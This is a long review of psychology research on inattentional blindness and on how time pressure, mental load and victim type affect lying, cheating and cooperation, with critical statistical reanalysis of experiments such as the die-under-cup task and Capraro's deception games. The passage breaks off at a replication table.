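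Viewers can fail to recognize a theft because they missed it or because they took it for something innocent, and the remedies differ. Those who missed it need a lighter task or someone else to keep watch, while those who misread it need to know more about the situation, such as whose bag it is. A nurse who sees only that a colleague is writing has the second problem, and a quieter shift might not solve it.

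Simons has suggested an intermediate possibility, that some people are aware of an unexpected object but take in too little of it to register that it is new or noteworthy. He calls this inattentional agnosia. A person in this state could be truthful both in saying "I saw some people over there" and in denying having seen a fight.

Self-interest can direct attention, just as the demands of a task can. In *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots*, Pittarello, Leib and colleagues (2015) briefly showed participants a cross on a screen and then several dice. Participants had to report the number on the die nearest to where the cross had been, and that number determined their pay. The researchers varied whether the second-nearest die showed a higher or a lower number.

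Suppose the nearest die shows 3. Someone who misremembers the position of the cross may report the second-nearest die instead. Honest mistakes of this kind should be about as common when the second-nearest die shows 5 as when it shows 1. But when the position of the cross was ambiguous, participants' mistakes tended to favour their own pay. Eye-tracking also showed that they attended more to the tempting number.

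The researchers conclude that ambiguity creates an ethical blind spot by letting attention drift towards the tempting information. This could help people justify cheating to themselves, since someone who has mostly looked at the 5 can more easily believe that it was the right die. However, some participants may have decided to claim the 5 and then looked at it, and eye movements alone cannot rule this out. According to PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions*, people cheated only when the situation was ambiguous enough for them to justify it morally, which suggests that many had some sense of what was acceptable.

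The same mechanism might lead people to overlook wrongdoing by others. An accountant who will lose a client if the books are false has a reason to focus on the pages that add up. But the dice evidence doesn't test this, because participants were looking at numbers that determined their own pay and nobody else was doing anything wrong.

### What people retain when they report nothing

Nearly all the figures on inattentional blindness depend on what people say when a researcher asks whether they noticed anything. Someone who glimpsed something may say no because they are unsure, couldn't describe it, or don't want to seem to have neglected the task. Nartker and colleagues investigated this in five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 people.

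In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth round, a red line also appeared at one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of 374 participants, 107 (29%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked them to guess whether it had been on the left or the right. 64% of them answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing alone. If some of them knew the side and the rest guessed, about 27% of them knew. About 21% of all participants, instead of 29%, would then have had no idea where the line was.

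In a later experiment, even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance, at a level equivalent to about 60% correct.

The researchers also tested some participants without showing them an extra object. In the largest experiment of this kind, 7% of these participants said they had noticed something, while 29% of those shown an extra object said they had not. The much lower rate of false reports suggests that participants said yes only when they were fairly sure.

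That experiment also resembled a real incident more closely, because the object stayed on the screen for five seconds while participants counted bouncing squares. Those who denied noticing it still identified its colour and shape better than chance, but not which side it had been on. The effects were small, equivalent to an unbiased guesser getting about 52% of answers right for colour and 55% for shape. People who deny noticing something may therefore still retain a trace of it.

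Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention weakens perception without abolishing it. They tentatively interpret the remaining perception as conscious, but acknowledge that it could be unconscious. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper called the conclusion "modest but important" and took it to be mainly about the weakness of some ways of questioning people afterwards.

Another explanation is that people see the object but forget it before anyone asks. Ward and Scholl tested this by telling people to respond at once if anything unexpected happened. Of 100 people who had missed an earlier unexpected event, 13 still missed the final one, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing*. Ward and Scholl take this as evidence that inattentional blindness is a failure to see rather than to remember. The result does suggest that forgetting cannot explain every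 case. But the other 87 people noticed the final event, and the instruction may have changed what they were looking for, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how often people forget.

None of these traces amounts to moral recognition. A person who can guess that a shape was orange has not understood what the shape was or why it mattered. The experiments also did not test whether people still sense that something is wrong.

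### What follows for "I did not see it"

Most people find it hard to believe that someone failed to notice wrongdoing because they were attending to something else. Chabris reports in *Selected Publications* that 78% of respondents in a telephone survey of the US population agreed that unexpected objects generally grab attention. Simons explains that people remember the unexpected things they noticed and never find out about most of those they missed, so they think they notice nearly everything.

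Jurors' beliefs about how often an honest officer would miss a beating can greatly change how they interpret a denial. Suppose that an officer who is covering for colleagues will always deny seeing the beating, while an honest officer will deny it only if he missed it. If a juror thinks that one honest officer in twenty would miss it, he will regard a denial as 20 times as likely from a liar as from an honest officer. If 65% would miss it, as in the night-time experiment, a denial is only about 1.5 times as likely from a liar and reveals very little about the officer's honesty. Jurors would then have to rely on other evidence, such as how close he was, what he was looking at and whether he had lied about anything else.

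Conley's case is unusual, but failing to notice something is a common excuse. *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness* points out that lawyers and courts may also have to deal with drivers who fail to notice other road users and doctors who miss abnormalities on scans.

Nartker and colleagues' results give limited support for pressing witnesses for details, even though people tend to say no when they are unsure. Their method reveals a trace in a large group, but an individual who picks left or right at random will be correct half the time. Pressing can also do harm. In one of the video experiments, people who had missed the theft were more susceptible to misleading information afterwards. In a study of 206 people who watched an assault on video, those who had missed it were less accurate than the others when answering specific questions, but not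 when recalling events freely. *Witnesses who experience inattentional blindness* therefore recommends that interviewers give priority to free recall.

Failing to notice a wrong may not fully excuse someone, because people have some control over what they attend to. Most bystanders have no duty to watch for crimes. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* lists police officers, security guards, bank tellers and convenience store workers among the few who usually receive instructions about what to look out for. A guard who misses a theft because he is playing a game on his phone may not have seen it, but he can be at fault for playing the game. If he missed it because his employer had also told him to count every customer, much of the blame belongs to the employer. If he stood to gain by not seeing the theft, his claim that he didn't see it deserves more scrutiny.

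## Lying and cheating under time pressure

People in most cheating experiments know from the start that they could gain by lying, unlike a guard who misses a theft because he is looking elsewhere. Researchers have mainly used two kinds of task, a private die roll and a game in which a lie takes money from another participant, and the early results pointed in opposite directions.

### Detecting lies in a group

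In the die-under-cup task, a participant shakes a die under a paper cup, looks at it through a small hole in the top and reports the number. Researchers pay more for higher reported numbers. Nobody else sees the die, so someone who rolls a 2 can claim a 6 with no risk of being caught.

Researchers can't tell whether any one person who reports a six is lying, because honest people roll a six one time in six. But if 25 out of 60 people report a six, when chance would produce about ten, some of them have almost certainly lied.

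Researchers often compare averages instead. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. In one version of the task, participants roll three times but should report only the first result. Rolling again removes the evidence of the first roll, which reassures participants that nobody can check it. Participants can also use the later rolls as a self-serving justification for lying, since someone who rolled a 2 and then a 5 did see a 5.

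If everyone reported the highest of three die rolls, the average would be 4.96. The chance that none of the three rolls is a six is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or 58%, so the highest roll is a six 42% of the time. Similar calculations give 28% for a five, 17% for a four, 9% for a three, 3% for a two and 0.5% for a one. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives 4.96.

A group that averages 4.2 is 0.7 above the honest average. Reporting the best roll adds 1.46 on average, so about 48% of the group (0.7 ÷ 1.46) must have reported their best roll. Only a little over half of these people lied, because 42% of the time the first roll is at least as high as the other two.

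The calculation depends on how people cheat, because the average alone doesn't show whether many people told small lies or fewer people told large ones. If the cheats claimed a six whatever they rolled, cheating by 28% of the group could produce the same average of 4.2.

### Two small experiments

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, used the task to test whether self-interest comes first and reflection restrains it. In one experiment, 76 students rolled three times and reported the first roll. Students picked at random for payment received ten shekels (about $2.50) per point. Some students had 20 seconds to make all three rolls and type a number, and the rest had no limit. In the other experiment, 74 students rolled only once, which removed the justification, and those under time pressure had eight seconds to report. The researchers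 excluded students who missed the limit, which left 72 in each experiment.

| Experiment | Average report, hurried | Average report, unhurried | Difference | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, 20-second limit | 4.56 | 3.87 | 0.69 | Z = 2.03, p = .04 |
| One roll, 8-second limit | 4.38 | 3.42 | 0.96 | Z = 2.17, p = .03 |

The unhurried students who rolled once reported numbers much like those of a fair die. The other three groups' reports differed from that pattern by more than chance would explain. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people lie automatically when tempted, but hold back when they have time to think, unless they can justify the lie to themselves.

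Hurried students had not simply forgotten their roll. The researchers paid two further groups of 13 students to remember their own rolls under the same time limits, and 25 of the 26 answers were correct.

But with only about 36 students in each condition, luck with the dice can produce large differences. A single honest roll has a standard deviation of 1.71, so the average of 36 honest rolls has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.28 (1.71 divided by the square root of 36). The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.4. Two groups of honest people would therefore differ by 0.69 or more about 9% of the time, and by 0.96 or more about 2% of the time.

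Shalvi and colleagues compared the ranks of the reports and found that the three-roll result was just significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the averages instead would give a p-value of about 6%, which narrowly misses that level.

Small groups also make it hard to detect a real effect. Suppose hurry doubled the share of people who report their best roll, from 25% to 50%. The group average would rise by only 0.36, and an experiment of this size would yield a significant difference about 15% of the time. To reach significance, the observed difference would have to be about twice the true one. A significant result from so few people is therefore likely to exaggerate the effect, even if the effect exists.

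The evidence about justifications is weaker still. Shalvi and colleagues claim that justifications matter when people have time, but this depends on comparing the unhurried students in the two experiments. These students averaged 3.87 in one experiment and 3.42 in the other, and the difference of 0.45 is barely larger than its standard error.

### Lies prepared in advance

In *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) objected that people can choose what to report before they roll the die. If they do, a limit on reporting time reveals little about how long it takes to decide to lie.

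In a short reply, *Honesty requires time*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013) argued that people who had decided beforehand would have lied equally often with and without a time limit. This is right if both groups prepared equally, but someone who expects to have only eight seconds has more reason to choose an answer in advance, and a six is the obvious choice.

Foerster and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 28 people rolled an eight-sided die 12 times for up to €2.50. On half the rolls, participants reported the number immediately. On the other half, they looked at the die and shook the cup again before reporting what they had seen. Before a short break, the immediate reports were close to the average of 4.5 expected from honest reporting, while the delayed reports were higher. After the break, the two kinds of report did not differ.

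Over the whole experiment, the difference between immediate and delayed reports was not significant, so the finding depends on the first six rolls of 28 people. Shalvi and colleagues point out that the second shake may have drawn attention to the high numbers a person could have rolled, and that nobody measured how long the reports took. They also treat the break as time to reflect and cite the lower reports after it as support for their own view. That claim is weak too, because reports before and after the break did not differ significantly overall.

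The original result had surprised Foerster and colleagues because people usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth in experiments where researchers tell them which questions to lie on. *Lying takes time* (Suchotzki and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of such studies.

Shalvi and colleagues accept this evidence but note that people who lie on instruction gain nothing by it. A strong motive and a simple lie could change the result. Practice also matters. *Color me honest! Time pressure and (dis)honest behavior* (Hausladen and Nikolaychuk, 2024) cites research in which rehearsed lies were quicker than spontaneous ones, including a study that detected no difference in speed between rehearsed lies and the truth. In the usual die task, everyone can prepare to say "six" in advance. Even if a lie takes a fraction of a second longer than the truth, eight seconds is plenty of time to tell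 it, so we cannot predict from response times how such a limit will affect honesty.

### Larger tests of the die result

In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) repeated the one-roll experiment twice, with preregistered plans and far more people. They also reanalysed the original results and concluded that these were statistically significant but weak evidence.

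In a replication with 428 participants, time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlation between the two was 0.05, and the Bayes factor was 16 in favour of no effect. However, the researchers tested people in large groups, which departed from the original procedure. People in a crowded room might take the task less seriously or worry that a neighbour could see their die.

Van der Cruyssen and colleagues therefore tested another 297 people in small groups. Time pressure again did not increase cheating. The correlation was 0.03, and the Bayes factor was 9.6 to 1 in favour of no effect, so mass testing does not explain the failure to replicate.

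If reports varied about as much as fair die rolls, these correlations amount to differences of roughly 0.2 and 0.1 points between the hurried and unhurried averages. A small effect remains possible, but allowing for chance, neither replication is compatible with one much larger than half a point. The original difference was 0.96 points.

A more recent preregistered experiment also found no clear effect. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, analysed 764 people in China who rolled virtual dice on their phones. Participants rolled three times and reported the first roll, and half of them had 13 seconds for the whole task. The researchers programmed the first roll never to be a six, so everyone could overstate it. Because they recorded the real rolls, they could count individual liars instead of inferring cheating from an average.

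Among the hurried participants, 27% cheated, compared with 25% of those who set their own pace. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points less cheating under time pressure to 8 points more. Time pressure made little difference to cheating, whether or not a lie would cost another participant money.

The time pressure was mild, though. Hurried participants took 10.4 seconds on average, and the others took 14.1. On a five-point scale of felt time pressure, the hurried group averaged 2.65 and the others 2.39. Participants may also have suspected that the app recorded their rolls, which would have discouraged lying in both groups. The experiment is good evidence that a little haste does not greatly increase cheating, but stricter time limits could have different effects.

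### Games in which hurried people lied less

Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, expected time pressure to make people more honest. He reasoned that honesty usually benefits people in everyday life, where they deal with the same friends and colleagues repeatedly. People therefore make a habit of it, and need time to work out that a lie would benefit them in a single anonymous encounter.

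In Capraro's deception game, each online participant belonged to Group 1 or Group 2 and had to report which. An honest report earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while a false one earned the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9. Participants read these rules and answered questions about them, but learned their group number only on the screen where they had to report it. He asked some to answer within 5 seconds and others to think for at least 30.

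Among 1,013 participants, 56.7% of those under time pressure told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those who answered after a delay. The gap was similar in each of three sessions. Random answers cannot explain it, because guessing would have moved the hurried group's honesty rate towards 50%, and the rate was well above that.

The design had two other weaknesses. A lie raised the combined earnings from 20 cents to 29, so some people may have thought lying did more good than harm. Capraro also showed every participant their own group number, so hurried people may have just typed the number in front of them.

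*Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2018) reported an experiment with 1,389 people that dealt with both problems. A lie now earned the participant 15 cents and the stranger five, so the total stayed at 20. Some participants saw their own group number and others saw the stranger's. If time pressure merely made people copy the number on the screen, it would increase honesty among those who saw their own number and reduce it among those who saw the stranger's.

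| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Their own group's | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| The other group's | 72.5% | 69.7% |

Time pressure did not reduce honesty in either case, and it increased honesty significantly only when people saw their own number. The two effects average to an increase in honesty of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 11). This average is the most useful figure because any tendency to copy what is on the screen raises one effect and lowers the other.

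The effect is modest. The experiment had no group that decided at its own pace, so it does not show whether hurry increased honesty or the compulsory wait reduced it. Only 8.4% of the hurried participants met the five-second limit, and the hurried group took 10.5 seconds on average. The researchers kept the late answers, so many of the hurried participants had some time to think.

Hurried people may also be honest because they do not realise that they could lie. In *Deception under time pressure*, Lohse, Simon and Konrad (2018) varied how long participants in a laboratory experiment had to reflect, and separately examined whether they had realised that they could misreport. Hurried participants were more honest. Extra time made participants more likely to realise that they could misreport, but had no effect on whether those who realised it did so.

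Suppose that 60% of unhurried people and 40% of hurried people spot an opportunity to lie, and that half of those who spot it lie. Then 30% of the unhurried group and 20% of the hurried group lie. The hurried group lies less because fewer of its members spot the opportunity, not because those who do are more likely to resist the temptation.

### What people know when the clock starts

Capraro argues that the die experiments did not test his prediction, because participants knew before the time limit began that a six would pay most. He adds that the same was true in a 2012 experiment by Gunia and colleagues, in which people who had time to think lied less. In his own game, participants knew that a lie would pay but could not know which number was the lie until the clock started.

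The tasks also differ in other ways that could matter:

| | Shalvi and colleagues' die task | Capraro's games |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the time limit starts | Which report pays most | That lying pays, but not which number is the lie |
| Who loses by a lie | The research budget | Another participant |
| Whether researchers can identify a liar | No | Yes |
| Comparison group | No time limit | Asked or made to wait at least 30 seconds |
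| Most that a lie can gain | 50 shekels, about $12.50 | 5 or 10 cents |

In their meta-analysis, Köbis and colleagues emphasize who a lie harms. The chance of detection could matter too. Shalvi and colleagues suggest that people who fear exposure may report honestly under time pressure because they have no time to consider whether they can get away with a lie. Because the two tasks differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference changes the effect of time pressure.

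Hausladen and Nikolaychuk mainly varied whether people could have a lie ready. In a preregistered experiment with 229 people, some rolled an ordinary die and others a die with a different colour on each side. Participants reported the result by clicking one of six buttons, and could see what a button paid only by moving the cursor over it. Those with the ordinary die could guess that a six would pay best, but those with the coloured die had to search to find the best-paying button. The researchers told the hurried groups that they would have between 6 and 12 seconds.

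Of the four groups, only hurried people with the ordinary die and unhurried people with the coloured die gave clear evidence of lying. This would fit the idea that time pressure encourages lies people already have in mind but hinders lies they still have to think of. However, each group had fewer than 60 people. The increase in reports under time pressure with the ordinary die fell just short of significance (p = .062), and time pressure had no significant effect with the coloured die. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues tested many more people with an ordinary die and found no increase in cheating under time pressure.

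Hausladen and Nikolaychuk also tracked the cursor and inferred from its movements that honesty takes more effort than an outright lie. They assumed that the first button a person visited showed their actual roll. But someone who rolled a 2 and had a lie prepared would move straight to the 6, and would therefore be counted as honest.

Failing to notice a chance to be dishonest keeps people honest only when the default action is honest. In Capraro's game and in Lohse and colleagues' experiment, people who don't think of lying tell the truth, but in the coffee shop, a customer who doesn't notice that the cashier gave him too much change keeps the extra money. Time pressure could therefore increase honesty in the two lying tasks and reduce it in the coffee shop without changing how tempted people are.

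## Mental load, victims and individual differences in dishonesty

A person who decides before rolling a die to report a six can meet almost any time limit. Van 't Veer, Stel and Van Beest (2014) made such planning harder and used cognitive load instead of a deadline. Their 173 participants memorised either two or eight letters and then rolled a die three times under a cup. They learned only just before reporting that the first roll would determine their pay.

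People remembering two letters reported an average first roll of 4.24, while those remembering eight reported 3.60, close to the honest average of 3.5. Allowing for chance, the heavier load lowered the reports by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. If everyone who lied reported the best of their three rolls, about half of the two-letter group lied, compared with about 7% of the eight-letter group. The groups did not differ on the second and third rolls, which paid nothing. People remembering eight letters also said they had seen nearly all their rolls, so they had not simply lost track of the dice.

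### Why a busy mind might lie less

The usual explanation is that constructing a lie, and perhaps a justification for it, takes mental capacity. Experiments in which researchers tell people when to lie partly support this. In one, people answered more slowly and failed to follow the instruction more often when told to lie than when told to tell the truth, according to *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Inferior Frontal Cortex Make Truth and Lie Responses More Similar*.

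However, people can find it hard to lie and still choose to do it. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review, describes how liars give themselves away more when an interviewer makes them tell their story backwards, but adds that such results leave open whether mentally busy people are more or less likely to choose to lie. In the die task, typing "6" takes far less invention than keeping up a false story, so any mental capacity needed to lie would have to go into noticing the opportunity or justifying the lie. Honest behaviour may need capacity too. *Morality in the time of cognitive famine* (Mitkidis, Lindeløv and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that people need cognitive resources both to cooperate with others and to exploit them.

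The result of the experiment by Van 't Veer and colleagues also has a simpler explanation. Participants' pay depended on how well they did on the memory task, so someone who expected to forget eight letters had less to gain from claiming a six.

In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis and colleagues (2023) had the same problem at first and then removed it. In their first experiment, 40 people each rolled a die 90 times while remembering two, five or eight letters. They earned a cent per point reported, but only if they could then name one of the letters. People reported lower rolls when they had more letters to remember. But they named the letter correctly 95% of the time with two letters and 65% of the time with eight, so a lie was also less likely to pay.

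In the second experiment, the bonus depended on a person's memory score across many rolls, so a lie was worth as much with a long string as with a short one. The 46 participants again reported lower numbers when they had more to remember. This result is harder to explain by incentives. It is also hard to explain by participants failing to notice that they could lie, since they rolled the die 180 times and had plenty of chances to realise that nobody was checking.

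The third experiment, with 66 people, showed no overall effect. Lying meant reporting high numbers when people could gain money and low numbers when they could lose it. Reports differed from 3.5 in the profitable direction by an average of 0.15 points with five letters and 0.18 with eleven. Load reduced lying to gain money but increased lying to avoid losing it, a reversal the researchers had not predicted. They had planned each of the last two experiments to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so one failure in two would not be surprising even if load does make people more honest.

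Wang, Kong and colleagues found the opposite in *Cognitive Load Increases Self-Serving Cheating*. In two experiments with 90 and 93 people, load increased lying across several tasks. None of these experiments is large, and together they support at most the claim that load can reduce lying in some versions of the die task.

### Pooling the experiments

Because these results are mixed, averaging over many experiments might reveal a tendency that a single experiment can't. Köbis and colleagues ran two meta-analyses of experiments that pushed some participants to rely on intuition. The first covered 73 effects and 12,711 people and measured how many people lied. The second covered 50 effects and 6,473 people and measured how large the lies were.

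They divided the 73 effects by victim. In 57, a lie harmed something abstract, such as the research budget, and in the other 16 it harmed a concrete person, such as another participant.

| Victim of the lie | Effect of intuition on the number of liars (log odds ratio) | Effect of intuition on the size of lies (Hedges's g) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Concrete | −0.04, not significant | −0.08, not significant |

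A log odds ratio of 0.38 would raise the share of liars from 40% to about 49%. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel two quick impulses, one to take the money and one to avoid hurting anybody. The first is unopposed when a lie costs only a research budget, but the two may cancel out when it costs another person money. If so, haste should encourage people to dodge fares or cheat on their taxes more than it encourages them to cheat a colleague.

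Köbis and colleagues estimate that the effects for abstract victims vary widely around the average of 0.38, from −0.86 to 1.63. If 40% of people lied to begin with, intuition would cut that figure to 22% at one end of the range and raise it to 77% at the other. The load experiment by Van 't Veer and colleagues produced the strongest shift towards honesty of all 57, which the victim explanation would not predict, because the lies cost only the research budget.

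### How well the victim explanation holds

The difference between abstract and concrete victims narrowly missed significance for the number of liars (p = .052). It was just significant for the size of lies (p = .047), but only five effects involved a concrete victim. The data also do not rule out an effect of intuition when a person is harmed. With concrete victims, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the number of liars runs from −0.44 to 0.37, which would move the 40% in the example to anywhere between 30% and 49%. The upper end is practically the same as the estimate for abstract victims.

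Köbis and colleagues found a sharper contrast in the seven most precise results on the number of liars, where intuition increased lying when the victim was abstract and reduced it when the victim was concrete. But all four results with a concrete victim came from Capraro's deception games, which compared hurried people with people who had to wait. The three with an abstract victim came from other researchers or other tasks, and one of them compared lying in a native language with lying in a foreign one. The contrast could therefore be due to the game, the forced wait or the way of inducing intuition. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that in many tasks a lie to a concrete victim is also a strategic move against an opponent.

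An experiment that changes only the victim avoids this confusion. Pitesa, Thau and Pillutla (2013) ran two, and in both, intuition increased lying when the money came from the research budget and reduced it when the money came from another participant. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but each of the eight groups contained only 22 to 26 people. The pattern did not appear in a larger, later experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which mild time pressure made little difference to lying, whether or not a lie would cost another participant money.

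The meta-analyses also predate the two large replications of the die experiment under time pressure. Köbis and colleagues included only a 17-person pilot by the same team. Even if both replications had found no effect, adding them would lower the pooled average only from 0.38 to about 0.36, because the results vary so much that the statistical model gives large studies little more weight than small ones. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to what time pressure does, and the replications are a better one.

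Studies without significant results often go unpublished, which can inflate the average effect. Köbis and colleagues asked researchers for unpublished data, which supplied 30 of the 73 effects. Among the effects on the number of liars, significant results were not clearly more common in published studies than in unpublished ones. In the data on the size of lies, however, the odds that a study had been published were 5.3 times as high if its result was significant.

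Another check adds studies in order of precision, starting with the most precise. For the size of lies with an abstract victim, the 14 most precise studies averaged an effect of 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.08. Adding the smaller studies raised the average to 0.26. Publication bias is one possible reason, as Köbis and colleagues say, and this makes the claim that intuition leads to larger lies much weaker than its tiny p-value suggests. The estimate for the number of liars did not rise in this way.

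Finally, they examined the significant p-values. If there were no real effects, these should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, but many more than expected were very small, so some of the experiments had probably detected something real. The test cannot identify which ones, and it is valid only if the data are genuine.

### Exhaustion, lost sleep and time of day

The largest group of effects in the meta-analysis came from experiments on ego depletion. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Too tired to tell the truth*, tested whether dishonesty rises after an initial act of self-control. Gino, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Unable to resist temptation*, reported four experiments in which it did. They also reported that depleted people were less aware of the moral side of the situation and that this accounted for the extra cheating. That would make the paper one of the few to link depletion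 to a failure of moral recognition. People who especially valued being moral did not cheat more when depleted.

One reason to doubt these findings is that ego depletion has replicated poorly. In projects led by Hagger (2016) and Vohs (2021), dozens of laboratories followed shared protocols and found average effects close to zero. They measured self-control and persistence, not cheating, so they did not refute the cheating results directly. But if a short taxing task barely affects self-control, it is unlikely to affect honesty much by weakening self-control.

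The second concerns the data. Since 2021, journals have retracted several papers on dishonesty amid allegations of fraud. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators state who collected and holds the data for their joint papers, has an entry for the 2011 paper. Her three co-authors answered that they had never had the raw data and could not reproduce the results. Two said that she had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and the third did not know. According to the entry's latest note, from November 2023, the co-authors had asked for the data and would decide what to do once they received it. The note records no retraction. Readers should not rely on the results while nobody else can check them, although none of this shows that the results are false.

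The meta-analysis does not depend heavily on this work. It includes three effects from the 2011 paper and one from Mead and colleagues, each about three times the average effect or more. Leaving out all four lowers the estimate for abstract victims from 0.38 to about 0.32. In the earlier example, this would lower the share of people who lie from 49% to 48%.

Sleep loss could affect honesty even if the theory of ego depletion is wrong, because it is known to impair attention. The meta-analysis includes three experiments on sleep loss, two by Welsh and colleagues and an unpublished one by Khaw and Christian. It also includes two experiments on the "morning morality effect", Kouchaki and Smith's (2014) claim that people behave less ethically as the day goes on.

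| Experiment | Liars among people short of sleep, or tested later in the day | Liars in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, Welsh and colleagues (2014) | 61 of 113 (54%) | 57 of 116 (49%) |
| Sleep, Welsh and colleagues (2018) | 30 of 80 (38%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Sleep, Khaw and Christian | 23 of 41 (56%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |
| Time of day, Kouchaki and Smith's third experiment | 33 of 51 (65%) | 22 of 51 (43%) |
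| Time of day, Kouchaki and Smith's fourth experiment | 20 of 21 (95%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |

The sleep experiments found no evidence that tired people lie more. Across the experiments, 49% of participants who were short of sleep lied, compared with 52% of the others. A small difference in either direction remains possible.

Both time-of-day experiments point towards more lying later in the day, but they are small. Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) argue that the effect depends on whether someone is a morning or an evening person. If so, a study that mixes the two types could find no difference between morning and evening even though the time of day affects everyone in it. Köbis and colleagues include one experiment by Gunia, Barnes and Sah, in which 6 of 69 people lied in one group and 7 of 73 in the other.

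### People with different first impulses

Effects could cancel out in the same way for honesty in general. Greene and Paxton's brain-scanning experiment suggested that honest people did not have to restrain themselves, while cheats worked harder even when they told the truth. Other imaging studies seem to conflict with this. According to PsyPost's summary, brain regions associated with cognitive control are active when people override dishonest impulses, and disrupting this control makes dishonesty more likely.

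Speer and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to reconcile these findings. They scanned the brains of people who could earn money by claiming to have found three differences between two pictures, even when there were fewer. More activity in cognitive control regions was associated with honest answers among people who cheated often, and with cheating among people who were usually honest. Speer and colleagues concluded that cognitive control helps people act against their own habit.

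If they are right, taking away time or mental capacity should make habitual cheats lie more and mostly honest people lie less. For example, habitual cheats might lie on 70% of occasions when they can think and 85% when they can't, while the rates for mostly honest people might be 25% and 10%.

| Share of habitual cheats in the sample | Lies with time to think | Lies without it | Apparent effect of haste |
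|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38.5% | 32.5% | More honesty |
| 50% | 47.5% | 47.5% | None |
| 70% | 56.5% | 62.5% | More dishonesty |

Haste affects everyone in the middle row, but the average stays the same because the effects cancel out. Differences between samples could also produce the contradictory results of the load and time-pressure experiments, even if the methods were the same.

This explanation is attractive, but it could fit almost any average result after the fact. The brain data cannot confirm it either, because activity that accompanies a choice may not have caused it, and control regions are also active when people merely find a decision difficult. A proper test would measure how often each person cheats in one session and, in another, randomly assign people to decide with or without a mental load. If the explanation is right, habitual cheats should lie more under load and honest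 people should lie less.

Reis and colleagues came close to such a test by recording many rolls from each person under both light and heavy load. Their results do not fit the prediction well. When they left out the people who lied most, the effect of load was no longer significant in any experiment, and in the first experiment it was also smaller. They suggest that much of the effect may have come from frequent liars, who became more honest under load. This evidence is tentative because each experiment had few participants and the researchers identified the frequent liars from the same rolls they were trying to explain.

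## Cooperation and moral dilemmas under time pressure

Researchers have also used the deadlines and memory tasks from the lying experiments to study whether people share money with strangers and whether they approve of killing one person to save several. It is much less clear what a good answer would be in these studies than in the lying experiments, where there is little doubt about which answer is dishonest. Tens of thousands of people have taken part, and striking early effects have again shrunk as the samples grew.

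### A game about sharing

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies of economic games, in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. But fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so in two of the studies, both using a public goods game, the researchers assigned time limits at random.

Four strangers receive $4 each and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar that a player contributes returns 50 cents to her and gives 50 cents to each of the others. If all four put in everything, each goes home with $8. If one keeps her $4 while the others put in everything, she gets $10 and they get $6. The game is anonymous and lasts one round, so a player who keeps her money risks neither her reputation nor retaliation.

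Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least 10. In the laboratory version, with college students, the hurried players contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than those who waited. This figure excludes everyone who broke the time limit, and about half the players failed to answer in time. With everyone included, the gap was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 19.0).

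Rand and his colleagues explain the effect with the social heuristics hypothesis. People whose everyday dealings reward cooperation develop a habit of cooperating and carry it into the laboratory, while people who have learned that cooperation doesn't benefit them carry in selfish habits. Deliberation pushes everyone towards selfishness in a game like this one, because they realise that keeping the money earns them more. Haste should therefore increase cooperation among people with cooperative habits and make little difference to the rest. Capraro's prediction that hurried people would be more honest rests on similar reasoning.

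The hypothesis also implies that the effect should fade among people who have played many such games and learned that selfishness pays in them. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, cite evidence that it does. In their own experiment, time pressure increased cooperation when they described the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative description. They argue that people who cooperate in a competition can't just be doing what the situation seems to call for. That is a fair point, but the missing effect under the standard description fits the hypothesis poorly. If experience and wording can both remove the effect, supporters can easily explain away almost any single null result.

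### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory version with 3,596 people in 12 countries. The laboratories registered their plans in advance, and the report includes every completed study regardless of its result. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the procedure.

| Players included | Effect of time pressure in the original experiment | Effect in the 21 laboratories (95% confidence interval) |
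|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.4 points (−2.6 to 1.9) |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | +15.3 points | +10.4 points (6.2 to 14.4) |

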